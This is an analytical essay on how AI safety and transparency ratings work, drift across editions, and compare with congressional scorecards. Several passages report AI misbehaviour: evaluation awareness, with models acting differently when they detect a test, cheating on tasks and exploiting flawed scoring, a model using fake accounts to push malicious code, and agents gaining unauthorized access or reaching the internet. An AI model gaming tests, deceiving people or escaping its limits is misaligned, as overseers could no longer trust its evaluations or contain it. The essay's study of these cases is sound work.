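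Other recommendations would be easier to meet on paper. The institute gives Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three pieces of advice, including to publish a safety framework and publicize a whistleblower policy. A company could have lawyers write both documents in a few weeks without changing how it trains or releases models. Meta's D+ for governance suggests that such documents would earn only partial credit, since reviewers considered how Meta had treated a former insider as well as its whistleblowing policy.

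A published whistleblowing policy is still useful, since employees can hold a company to it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published one, and by summer 2026 Anthropic had too. The index may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, because it had specifically praised OpenAI for publishing its policy. But governments were also writing whistleblower protections into AI rules at the time, and Anthropic could have had reasons of its own.

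### Taking credit for a pledge and then weakening it

Companies can also earn credit for a promise they later withdraw. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some have made pausing depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The retreat seems to have lowered their overall grades only slightly. Anthropic changed its policy between the last two editions of the index, and its score went from 2.67 to 2.66. OpenAI's fell by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. The effect was more visible within the Safety Frameworks domain, where Google DeepMind fell from at least a C+ to a C. But Meta, which had also weakened its pledge, rose from at best a D+ to a C-. The institute credited Meta for giving more detail on how it identifies risks.

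These comparisons are rough, since the grades are reviewers' judgments and the companies may have improved in other ways. But a company evidently can give up one of its most important promises and keep nearly the same score, partly because the pledge is one part of a framework, and all the frameworks together make up one sixth of the score.

There is no good evidence that the companies made these promises to get better grades. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, more than a year before the first edition of the index. Competition is a simpler explanation for the retreat. But the earlier grades still misled anyone who relied on them, because part of the credit was for a commitment that didn't last. A pledge to pause barely constrains a company until its models approach the threshold, so reviewers can't know in advance whether the company will keep it.

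The index didn't prevent the retreat either. The institute has recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse course, but only after the fact.

### Signing a voluntary code

Signing a code is even easier. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D- for Safety Frameworks partly because they had signed general safety pledges. If reviewers had given them no points in that domain, each company's overall score would have fallen by at most 0.17 points. Both would still have had a D- overall, so the pledges didn't decide whether they passed.

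Stanford's data allow a broader test. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice (counting xAI, which signed only part of it) scored 11.2 points higher for transparency than those that hadn't. But without IBM, a signatory that scored 95 out of 100, the gap is about 4 points. Mistral signed the whole code and scored 18. The code came out while Wan and colleagues were still collecting information, so they don't think it had affected companies' transparency yet.

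Companies have a worse record on an earlier promise, made to the Biden administration, to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they were doing this, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. Those companies may have been protecting their models without saying so, but outsiders had no way to know.

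A rating does seem to have helped here. For its 2025 index, Stanford asked companies to describe their protections against model theft, and 8 of the 13 it scored had done so. Wan and colleagues say the index led companies to release some of the information for the first time. The two groups of companies were not the same, so the figures can't be compared directly. A description of security measures doesn't show that they work, but it does give customers and governments something to ask questions about.

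### Answering the rater's questions

The Future of Life Institute's results can't show whether answering its survey raises a company's grade or whether safer companies are more willing to answer. A similar question arises with Stanford's index, and its evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and Stanford's researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. The first group averaged 54 points and the second 25. To check whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can't satisfy just by writing a report, because they depend on something public, such as whether it has released its model's weights or a change log. The companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 out of 6 compared with 3.5, but this gap is much smaller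 than the one in the overall scores. So a good part of their advantage probably came from writing their own reports.

Companies also raised their scores by responding to the drafts. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 of the 100 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

A company that answers a question about its training data has become more transparent, which is mostly what Stanford wants. When a company tells the Future of Life Institute about its testing, its grade on the AI Safety Index becomes more accurate, but its models are no safer than before. If the grade rises, readers may think the company's practices have improved.

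Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be in a position to know, but he is judging his own project. He pointed to the number of companies taking part, but five had answered in the previous edition too. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth place to seventh, but reports about misuse of its Grok model more likely explain the fall.

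### Why transparency scores rose and then fell

With three editions, Stanford's index is the best record of how AI companies' scores change once someone starts grading them. Six companies appear in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
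| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 took about six months. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) used the same 100 indicators as before but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves. On average, each company released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators.

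AI21 Labs' score tripled even though Stanford assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Outsiders knew far more about the model, but it was no safer. The index clearly caused some of the disclosure, since the companies wrote the reports at Stanford's request. Bommasani and colleagues claim less about the overall trend, saying only that the index likely contributes to greater transparency.

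Some of the points were easy to earn. A company could get one for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", which gives a reader almost no information. For 2025, Stanford made this indicator harder to satisfy with an empty answer by asking instead for a list of the abilities that a company had specifically trained its model to have.

Another change in 2025 may have created a loophole. A company can now earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. This is fair to a developer that depends on a cloud provider for its energy figures. But Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data even though Wan and colleagues say no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Writer had told them it lacked key information from its customers, so it probably earned some of those points by explaining what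 it didn't know.

The average fell in 2025 partly because Stanford changed most of the indicators and scored different companies, but also because some companies disclosed less. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data for its earlier model but not for its newer one. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 and didn't publish one for Llama 4. A company that discloses something about one model because of a rating may not disclose it about the next.

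IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95. Although almost all of its answers followed the format of Stanford's examples, which could look like teaching to the test, they had substance. IBM revealed, for instance, that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and only one other company gave a figure for its costs.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took the middle five places in the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these larger companies want to avoid scoring badly but have little reason to stand out. If so, a rating may be good at getting companies off the bottom but much less good at pushing them toward the top.

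### Evidence that grading can improve a product

The clearest sign that an outside rating can change more than paperwork comes from facial recognition. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that accuracy differed widely between demographic groups. A follow-up test a year later found that all three had narrowed the differences considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, had differences about as large as the original three had in 2017.

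Bommasani and colleagues cite this work as a model for studying an index's effects. The comparison makes it more likely that the first test caused the improvement, because a general advance in the technology should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But it covers only five companies, and those in the first test knew which differences the researchers would measure, so they could have worked on these and neglected other faults. Even so, anyone who ran the follow-up test would have seen a better product, and a company that has only rewritten its policies has no such improvement to show.

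### Tuning models to known safety tests

Direct tests are also vulnerable, because a company can train its models on the test questions or on very similar ones. The Future of Life Institute advises Mistral to "improve weak safety benchmark performance". Mistral could do so by making its models safer, or by training them to recognize the kinds of requests that appear on the best-known tests.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had made its model safer or only tuned it to the tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its models' abilities. Those tests don't measure safety, but companies have no obvious reason to be more open about safety tests. None of this is evidence that a company has tuned a model to raise its safety grade. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety score but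 got only a C- for Current Harms, which suggests the reward for such tuning would also be small.

### When models recognize a test

A model may also behave differently during a test without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. In March 2026 OpenAI said that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

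*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it had been given was probably fictional. The findings came from a lab called Neo Research, which also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

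Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they noticed a test, which would make their scores too high.

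Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's purpose changed the results substantially, improving them when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. A model that treats a safety test as a test of whether it can finish a job might proceed despite a warning that would otherwise stop it. Safety scores can therefore be too low as well as too high.

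A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that benchmark scores can overstate how well a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior, it cheated in only 7 percent. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

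The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The line that peralice added revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behavior. That strongly hints at the test's purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters. Still, peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also cheated least on a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It did so about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice tried it on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, it exploited them. A model that avoids obvious traps but exploits accidental flaws would look more honest in tests than it is, like a senator who follows a group's wishes only on the votes the group has said it will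 score.

This is a reason to be cautious about good test results, such as the very low rate of cheating that Gray Swan found for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model may well be better behaved than its rivals, but its rate would look the same if it were only better at recognizing the test.

Besides testing its models, OpenAI monitors them during training and internal use and has AI agents look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Outside raters can run their own tests, but they can't watch how a model behaves inside the company they are grading, so they have to trust the company for that evidence.

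## Can grades from different years be compared?

A legislator's score can change even if nobody games it, because the rater may have changed the test. This probably happened to southern House Democrats between 1942 and 1944. An AI company's grade can also change when an index adds indicators, brings in new reviewers or uses different evidence. Political scientists developed a correction for legislators' scores, but it requires many legislators whose views stay the same.

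### How a new set of votes moves the scale

Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, pointed out that interest groups score different votes each year and in each chamber, so the scale behind the scores can shift and stretch. A shift adds or removes the same number of points for everyone, while a stretch widens or narrows the gaps between members. Their model is:

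*raw score = a + b × x + noise*

Here *x* is a member's underlying score, *a* is the year's shift and *b* is the year's stretch. In a base year, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. To express another year's score in base-year terms, a researcher subtracts *a* and divides by *b*. Groseclose and colleagues compare this to an inflation index, which converts prices from different years into a single year's dollars.

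Suppose a liberal group rates five members in two years.

| Member | Year 1 | Year 2, raw | Year 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The gap between A and D shrank from 60 points to 30, so *b* is 0.5. A's raw score of 20 equals *a* plus half of 20, so *a* is 10. These two numbers fit B and C as well.

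By the raw scores, D became much less liberal and E didn't change, but by the adjusted scores, D didn't change and E moved 20 points to the left, or at least had an unusual year. A real estimate of the adjustment would include E, which would skew it slightly, but one exception hardly matters among the 435 members of the House. Adjusted scores can also exceed 100, and a perfect raw score in the second year becomes 180.

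### Members have to stay put

The method assumes that each member's underlying score is constant over a career, apart from random ups and downs. Some members can move left while others move right. But if every sitting member moved left together, the method would subtract the change as if the group had picked easier votes.

In *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022) tested whether members are that steady. They compared the answers House members gave between 1996 and 2008 to a questionnaire that the nonprofit Project Vote Smart sends to candidates. Most of the questions repeat from one election to the next, so the researchers could hold the issues constant, which no one can do with votes. Members' positions barely changed while they were in office. The parties moved apart almost entirely because more extreme members, mostly Republicans, replaced moderate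 ones.

However, NOMINATE estimates based on roll-call votes had suggested that about half of the growing distance between the parties came from sitting members whose records became more extreme. Moskowitz and colleagues' result supports the assumption that members' positions stay steady, but only about 28 percent of those who served in the period had answered a questionnaire at least twice, and answering one commits a politician to less than voting does. Members' positions also seem to have been less steady in the 1930s.

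### What the correction changed

After Groseclose and colleagues adjusted the scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), the average member of Congress showed a strong liberal trend from 1947 to 1994, followed by a turn to the right. The method treats each member's position as stable, so a trend like this has to come mainly from new members who differ from the ones they replace. Groseclose and colleagues also checked the scores against the American Conservative Union's ratings, and concluded that raw scores are not valid for comparing years or chambers. When they reworked two earlier studies, one on why senators vote as they do and one on Congress and the environment, they found that using adjusted scores instead of raw ones could greatly change the conclusions.

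Other researchers have since extended the series. *Adjusted ADA scores from 1947-2015* (2017), a blog post with data, merged two existing versions and corrected more than 150 records that were attached to the wrong member, often because two members had similar names. The post still reports many discrepancies in the years before 1972, apparently because researchers had treated the ADA's early tables differently. It offers two base years, 1980 and 1999. With 1999 as the base, the average member of the 2000s scores near 50, so even what counts as a "moderate" score depends on the base year.

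A more basic criticism is that a shift and a stretch can correct only linear distortion. Brunell and colleagues used the adjusted scores and approved of them, but warned that ratings by different groups are interchangeable "only to a certain extent", because each group bunches its opponents near zero. Bunched cutpoints make the distortion nonlinear. In the earlier example of two scorecards, members who scored 10, 40, 60 and 90 on the even one scored 0, 10, 90 and 100 on the bunched one. A straight line that fits the two moderates would give the first member a score of -110 instead of 0.

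### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has changed its index in every edition.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 |

Each new edition added a company, first DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud, then Mistral. The conversion from letters to numbers has stayed the same since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). In that first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

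Between the two 2025 editions, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added four indicators, including the one on its own superintelligence statement. It also moved lobbying from the Governance domain, where it was one of five indicators, to Information Sharing, where it became one of ten. If reviewers weighed indicators evenly, that move alone would have cut lobbying's share of the overall score from 3.3 to 1.7 percent.

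David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. Two of the previous eight reviewers left before the latest edition and one joined, and the Future of Life Institute describes the panel as "largely unchanged". But if the two who left had graded every company a full letter higher than their colleagues, their departure would have lowered every score by about 0.25. Outsiders can't check whether those two reviewers graded differently from the rest.

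### What the trend arrows mean

The Summer 2026 results include arrows that show whether each company's grade has gone up or down since the Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | none |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | down |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | none |
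| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | up |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | down |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | none |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | down |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | down |

The arrows follow the letter grades rather than the scores. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and got a down arrow because its score crossed the 2.3 boundary between a C+ and a C. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud almost four times as much, but their letter grades stayed the same, so neither got an arrow.

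OpenAI's fall from C+ to C therefore means very little. The company missed a C+ by about 0.02 points, a gap that one reviewer's grade in a single domain could have closed. The domain grades don't show a clear decline either. OpenAI fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed level in one.

An overall score can also stay steady while the grades behind it change. Anthropic's overall score changed by only 0.01, but its grade changed in all six domains. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B-, although reviewers in the same edition criticized the company for retreating from its promise to pause.

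Changes in rank need similar care. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) ranked the bottom five companies in the Winter 2025 edition from xAI in fourth place to Alibaba Cloud in eighth, although only 0.19 points separated them. Z.ai was fifth, 0.02 points ahead of Meta in sixth. When the next edition came out, Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

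xAI's drop is too large to dismiss as noise. Meta's score did rise, but it would have reached fourth place without improving at all, because the two companies just ahead of it fell. Meta also answered the survey in 2026 after declining in the previous edition, while xAI did the opposite, so part of the change in their scores may come from what reviewers could see.

### Are the indicators "largely stable"?

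The Future of Life Institute says that "holding its indicators largely stable across iterations" lets the index track how companies' practices change. The list of indicators did stay largely stable in the last two editions, since the institute dropped none and the two it added affect only one domain. But a stable list doesn't guarantee that grades are on the same scale, because reviewers choose their own weights, the evidence changes, and results from the same benchmark now describe a different model.

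Risk Assessment is a good place to check whether the grading scale has shifted, because its six indicators have barely changed since Summer 2025.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

Grades rose for six of the seven companies in Winter 2025, then fell for five of those six. Those five might all have improved their testing and then let it get worse within a year, but generous grading that winter would produce the same pattern. Reviewers may also have expected more in 2026 because the models had become more dangerous, in which case a company would deserve a lower grade for the same tests.

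Some of the decline could be real. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only biological-risk trials that used human participants, and by 2026 no company had run such a trial on its flagship model. A change in leniency also can't explain the whole decline, since the overall scores of the top three companies hardly moved while those of xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than half a point.

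The change in Anthropic's governance grade is harder to explain by the company's conduct. The grade fell from an A- in Summer 2025 to a B- in Winter 2025, even though the Future of Life Institute reported in the winter edition that Anthropic had improved its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. Between the two editions, the institute removed the lobbying indicator from the governance domain, and two reviewers joined the panel. The institute considered Anthropic relatively supportive of AI safety laws, so the company may have lost an indicator on which it scored well.

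Meta's grade for Current Harms poses the opposite problem, because the list of indicators did change. The grade fell from a D+ to a D- after the institute added an indicator on major incidents, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta's record may have worsened, or the new indicator may have drawn more attention to it. The earlier panel knew of such harms, since the institute had already advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides, but it had no separate indicator for them.

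### Why nine companies are too few

In principle, someone could apply Groseclose and colleagues' correction to the AI Safety Index. Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions. A straight line fitted to their scores, with Winter 2025 as the base, has a shift of -0.40 and a stretch of 1.15, which would mean that the newer edition's grading was harsher and widened the gaps between scores.

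But the estimate is too uncertain to use. With a 95 percent margin of error, the stretch could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5, so the new edition might have narrowed the gaps by a fifth or widened them by half. The companies also fall into a high group and a low group, with little data in between to fit the line, and a single company can move it noticeably. xAI's published 0.65 becomes 0.91 after the correction, or 1.01 if the calculation leaves out Meta. Either correction would attribute a large part of xAI's fall to harsh grading, when reviewers had a specific reason to mark the company down.

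Grading more companies would reduce the margin of error, but it wouldn't fix the method's central assumption. AI companies rewrite their policies, replace their models and reorganize their safety teams between editions, and they often move in the same direction. If the four companies that weakened their promises to pause had all lost points for it, the correction would have treated the drop as the effect of a stricter panel and removed it, even though it reflected one of the most important changes the index is supposed to detect.

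Exam designers run into a similar problem when few people take both versions of a test. In one study listed by NCME (2026), an American association of testing specialists, the versions differed markedly in difficulty. Treating their scores as equivalent produced substantial bias, but how well the proposed alternative worked depended on how similar the versions were.

### What repeated items could show

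Moskowitz and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, so they didn't need to estimate how the scale had moved. The institute could do something similar with the 35 indicators that its last two editions share, if it published a result for each one. Readers could then calculate each company's change on the shared indicators and look at the two new ones separately. The published grades currently cover whole domains, so the repeated indicators are of limited use.

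Repeated items work best for plain facts, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy or lets outsiders test a model before release. Whether a company's safety strategy seems credible would still depend on who was judging. Changes in wording also limit comparison. In 2026 the institute changed two survey questions to ask about outside testers' financial and governance ties to the company. The new questions are better, but the answers aren't directly comparable with answers to the old ones.

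An item's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. Moskowitz and colleagues quote the political scientist Nolan McCarty's warning that being liberal in 1939 meant something different from being liberal in 2009. AI changes much faster than politics did over that period. A set of tests that was thorough for a 2024 chatbot may be inadequate for a 2026 model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. A company could therefore pass the same item in both years and still have become less careful relative to the danger.

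## Is there anything to check the grades against?

Political scientists found the faults in scorecards because they could compare the scores with the full voting record. Kisaalita checked a teachers' union's scorecard this way, and Clinton and colleagues checked John Kerry's ranking. Nobody can check an AI company's grades this way, because there is no full record to compare them with.

Raters of AI companies have one advantage over raters of legislators, because a disaster can prove that a company's safety grade was too high. No event could prove that a senator ranked as the most liberal is really only the 16th most liberal.

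### No roll call for AI companies

All 435 House members vote on the same question, in the same words, on the same day. A member can skip an awkward vote, but the absence is recorded.

When a company skips a safety test, there may be no record that it did. Each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index mostly designs its own tests, runs them on its own models and decides which results to release. Two companies that report finding no dangerous abilities may have tested for different ones.

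The companies also work under different laws and customs. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". A company that reports a lot to its regulator but little to the public could be safer than its grade suggests.

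Even the companies don't always know how well their safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also revised a past risk rating, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had published its grades the month before. Any rater who had relied on the company's earlier account would have made the same mistake.

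### When rival raters agree

If several raters worked separately and reached the same result, their agreement might substitute for a record to check the grades against. The two best-known raters of Congress did score largely different votes. The American Conservative Union chose only one of the 20 Senate votes that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) scored in 1995, and the two groups' House lists had four votes in common.

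Their scores still matched closely. Brunell and colleagues calculated a correlation of -0.93 in the Senate and -0.92 in the House for 1971 to 1996, where -1 would mean that one group's scores exactly reversed the other's. The most likely reason is the single left-right line that Poole found in the ratings.

We can infer much less from the match about any single member, because each group gave its enemies similar scores near zero and its friends a wider range of scores. Brunell and colleagues estimated the range that held the middle 80 percent of ADA scores for House members with a given Conservative Union score, using adjusted scores that can go below 0 or above 100. The range ran from about -13 to 7 for members the Conservative Union gave a 100, and from about 60 to 102 for members it gave a 0. So even with a correlation of -0.92, the two groups could differ by 40 points over how liberal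 a member was.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that both raters make, such as one that comes from favoring close votes.

### How AI ratings rank the same companies

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored the companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 0 percent for a principle a framework didn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary practice. The institute graded company practice as a whole. The table also includes two ratings from July 2026.

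| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| FAR.AI's cost to jailbreak, July 2026 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | under $300 | not tested | $58 |

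In 2025 SaferAI and the institute agreed on first and second place but put the other three companies in a different order. If SaferAI had ranked the five at random, its order would have matched the institute's at least this well about one time in nine. Five companies are too few for their agreement to mean much, whereas Brunell and colleagues had 10,916 pairs of House scores.

Stanford's 2025 transparency index also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI, Google and Meta, with Meta last of the four, but it put Google above OpenAI.

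Tests of models can also give conflicting results. FAR.AI found xAI's Grok 4.5 the easiest of four models to jailbreak. A later version, Grok 4.7, came third on the security company F5's leaderboard with a score of 93.31, behind two of Anthropic's models (F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*). In an earlier edition, F5 Labs had given OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 65.35. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards between versions, or the two tests may measure different things, and a customer choosing a model can't tell which from the rankings alone.

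The raters agree most about Anthropic, which comes first or joint first among these companies every time. It may well deserve that rank, but it also publishes more than most of its rivals, which gives raters who work from documents more to credit. FAR.AI's result is better evidence that Anthropic deserves its rank, because FAR.AI's researchers tested the models by attacking them.

### Some of the agreement is built in

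The raters also share evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the four Safety Frameworks indicators rely partly on SaferAI, and one Existential Safety indicator relies partly on AI Lab Watch. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to report dangers, helped research another indicator, on the quality of whistleblowing policies. Four more indicators are benchmarks that other organizations designed.

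If reviewers gave the indicators in each domain equal weight, these ten, which draw at least partly on other organizations' work, would make up 32 percent of a company's overall score. By contrast, the two rival groups in Congress shared one Senate vote in 20.

The institute has good reasons to borrow from SaferAI, which has studied the frameworks closely. A second team starting from scratch might do worse. The institute also names its sources, and its reviewers can read the original documents. But if SaferAI misread a passage in a framework, the mistake could reach the panel's grading sheet, and the two ratings would then agree because they shared the mistake.

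The main AI safety raters also have similar aims. They all want companies to take more precautions or disclose more, and none has an obvious interest in showing that a low-graded company is safer than it looks. The ADA and the Conservative Union, by contrast, would each have been glad to catch the other in an error.

### Tests of released models

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to a roll-call vote, because its researchers ran the same attacks on every model under the same conditions. Such a test can refute a claim that a model's safeguards stop known attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that some successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories after about fifteen minutes with a search engine, so a model's failure against them is hard to attribute to an unusually skilled attacker.

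A good result proves less than a bad one, because a test may not include every attack. FAR.AI left out some attacks on purpose, and it found that expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards are improving but vulnerabilities remain.

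People can also agree on what happened in a test but disagree about why. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed on why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have become better at noticing tests. Only the first explanation would justify a higher safety grade.

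Tests of released models cannot check a grade for governance or show what happens when a company's own staff use a model before its release.

### Incidents

The summer of 2026 offered an unusually good chance to compare grades with events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in May AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and that in July they started hacking other companies. The post marks the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so it is hardly a neutral source. But it links to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and says the investigation showed that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

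The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, so the trouble had already begun when its panel gave OpenAI a C+ for Risk Assessment. The institute named OpenAI the leader in that domain.

The episode counts against the grade, though not decisively. A C+ already implies shortcomings, and the institute had identified the right weakness when it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model inside the company before that use became widespread. Someone who read that advice would have been less surprised than someone who saw only the letter grade.

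Anthropic had incidents too. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after it discovered some transcripts the search had missed while it was gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

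A count of incidents therefore depends on how hard a company looks for them. A company that never searched its transcripts could report none, and a rater who only counted incidents would rank it above Anthropic. Incidents are better for testing particular claims than for ranking companies. If an agent escapes onto the internet, that refutes a claim by its company that its agents can't get out, whatever happened at competitors.

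We can't check grades this way against the disasters that matter most, because they are too rare. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5 percent chance. There is a 94 percent chance that neither causes one in a given year, and a 54 percent chance that neither causes one in ten years. Even after ten years without a catastrophe, we would have little evidence about which company deserved the better grade.

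The companies' models would also change completely in that time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly all the risk comes from more powerful future models. On this view, current practice matters mainly as a sign of whether a company is honest and on track, so even a perfect record with today's models wouldn't show whether the company will handle future ones safely.

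### Disclosures required by law

New laws may give raters something more like a roll call. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to send reports on their models' risks to its AI Office.

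A rater could turn some of these duties into yes-or-no items for every covered company, such as whether it published the required report on time. A missing report would then affect a company's grade, much as a missed vote affects a legislator's rating. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say.

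The public would still see only part of this record. California will publish incident figures as anonymous totals, so readers won't learn which company had the incidents. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish. The European reports go to a regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company could train an equally dangerous model and disclose much less.

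Each company also writes its own framework, so the law can establish that a company has set a danger threshold, and perhaps that it has kept to it, but not that the threshold is at the right level. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A legal duty to publish such claims wouldn't make them easier to check.

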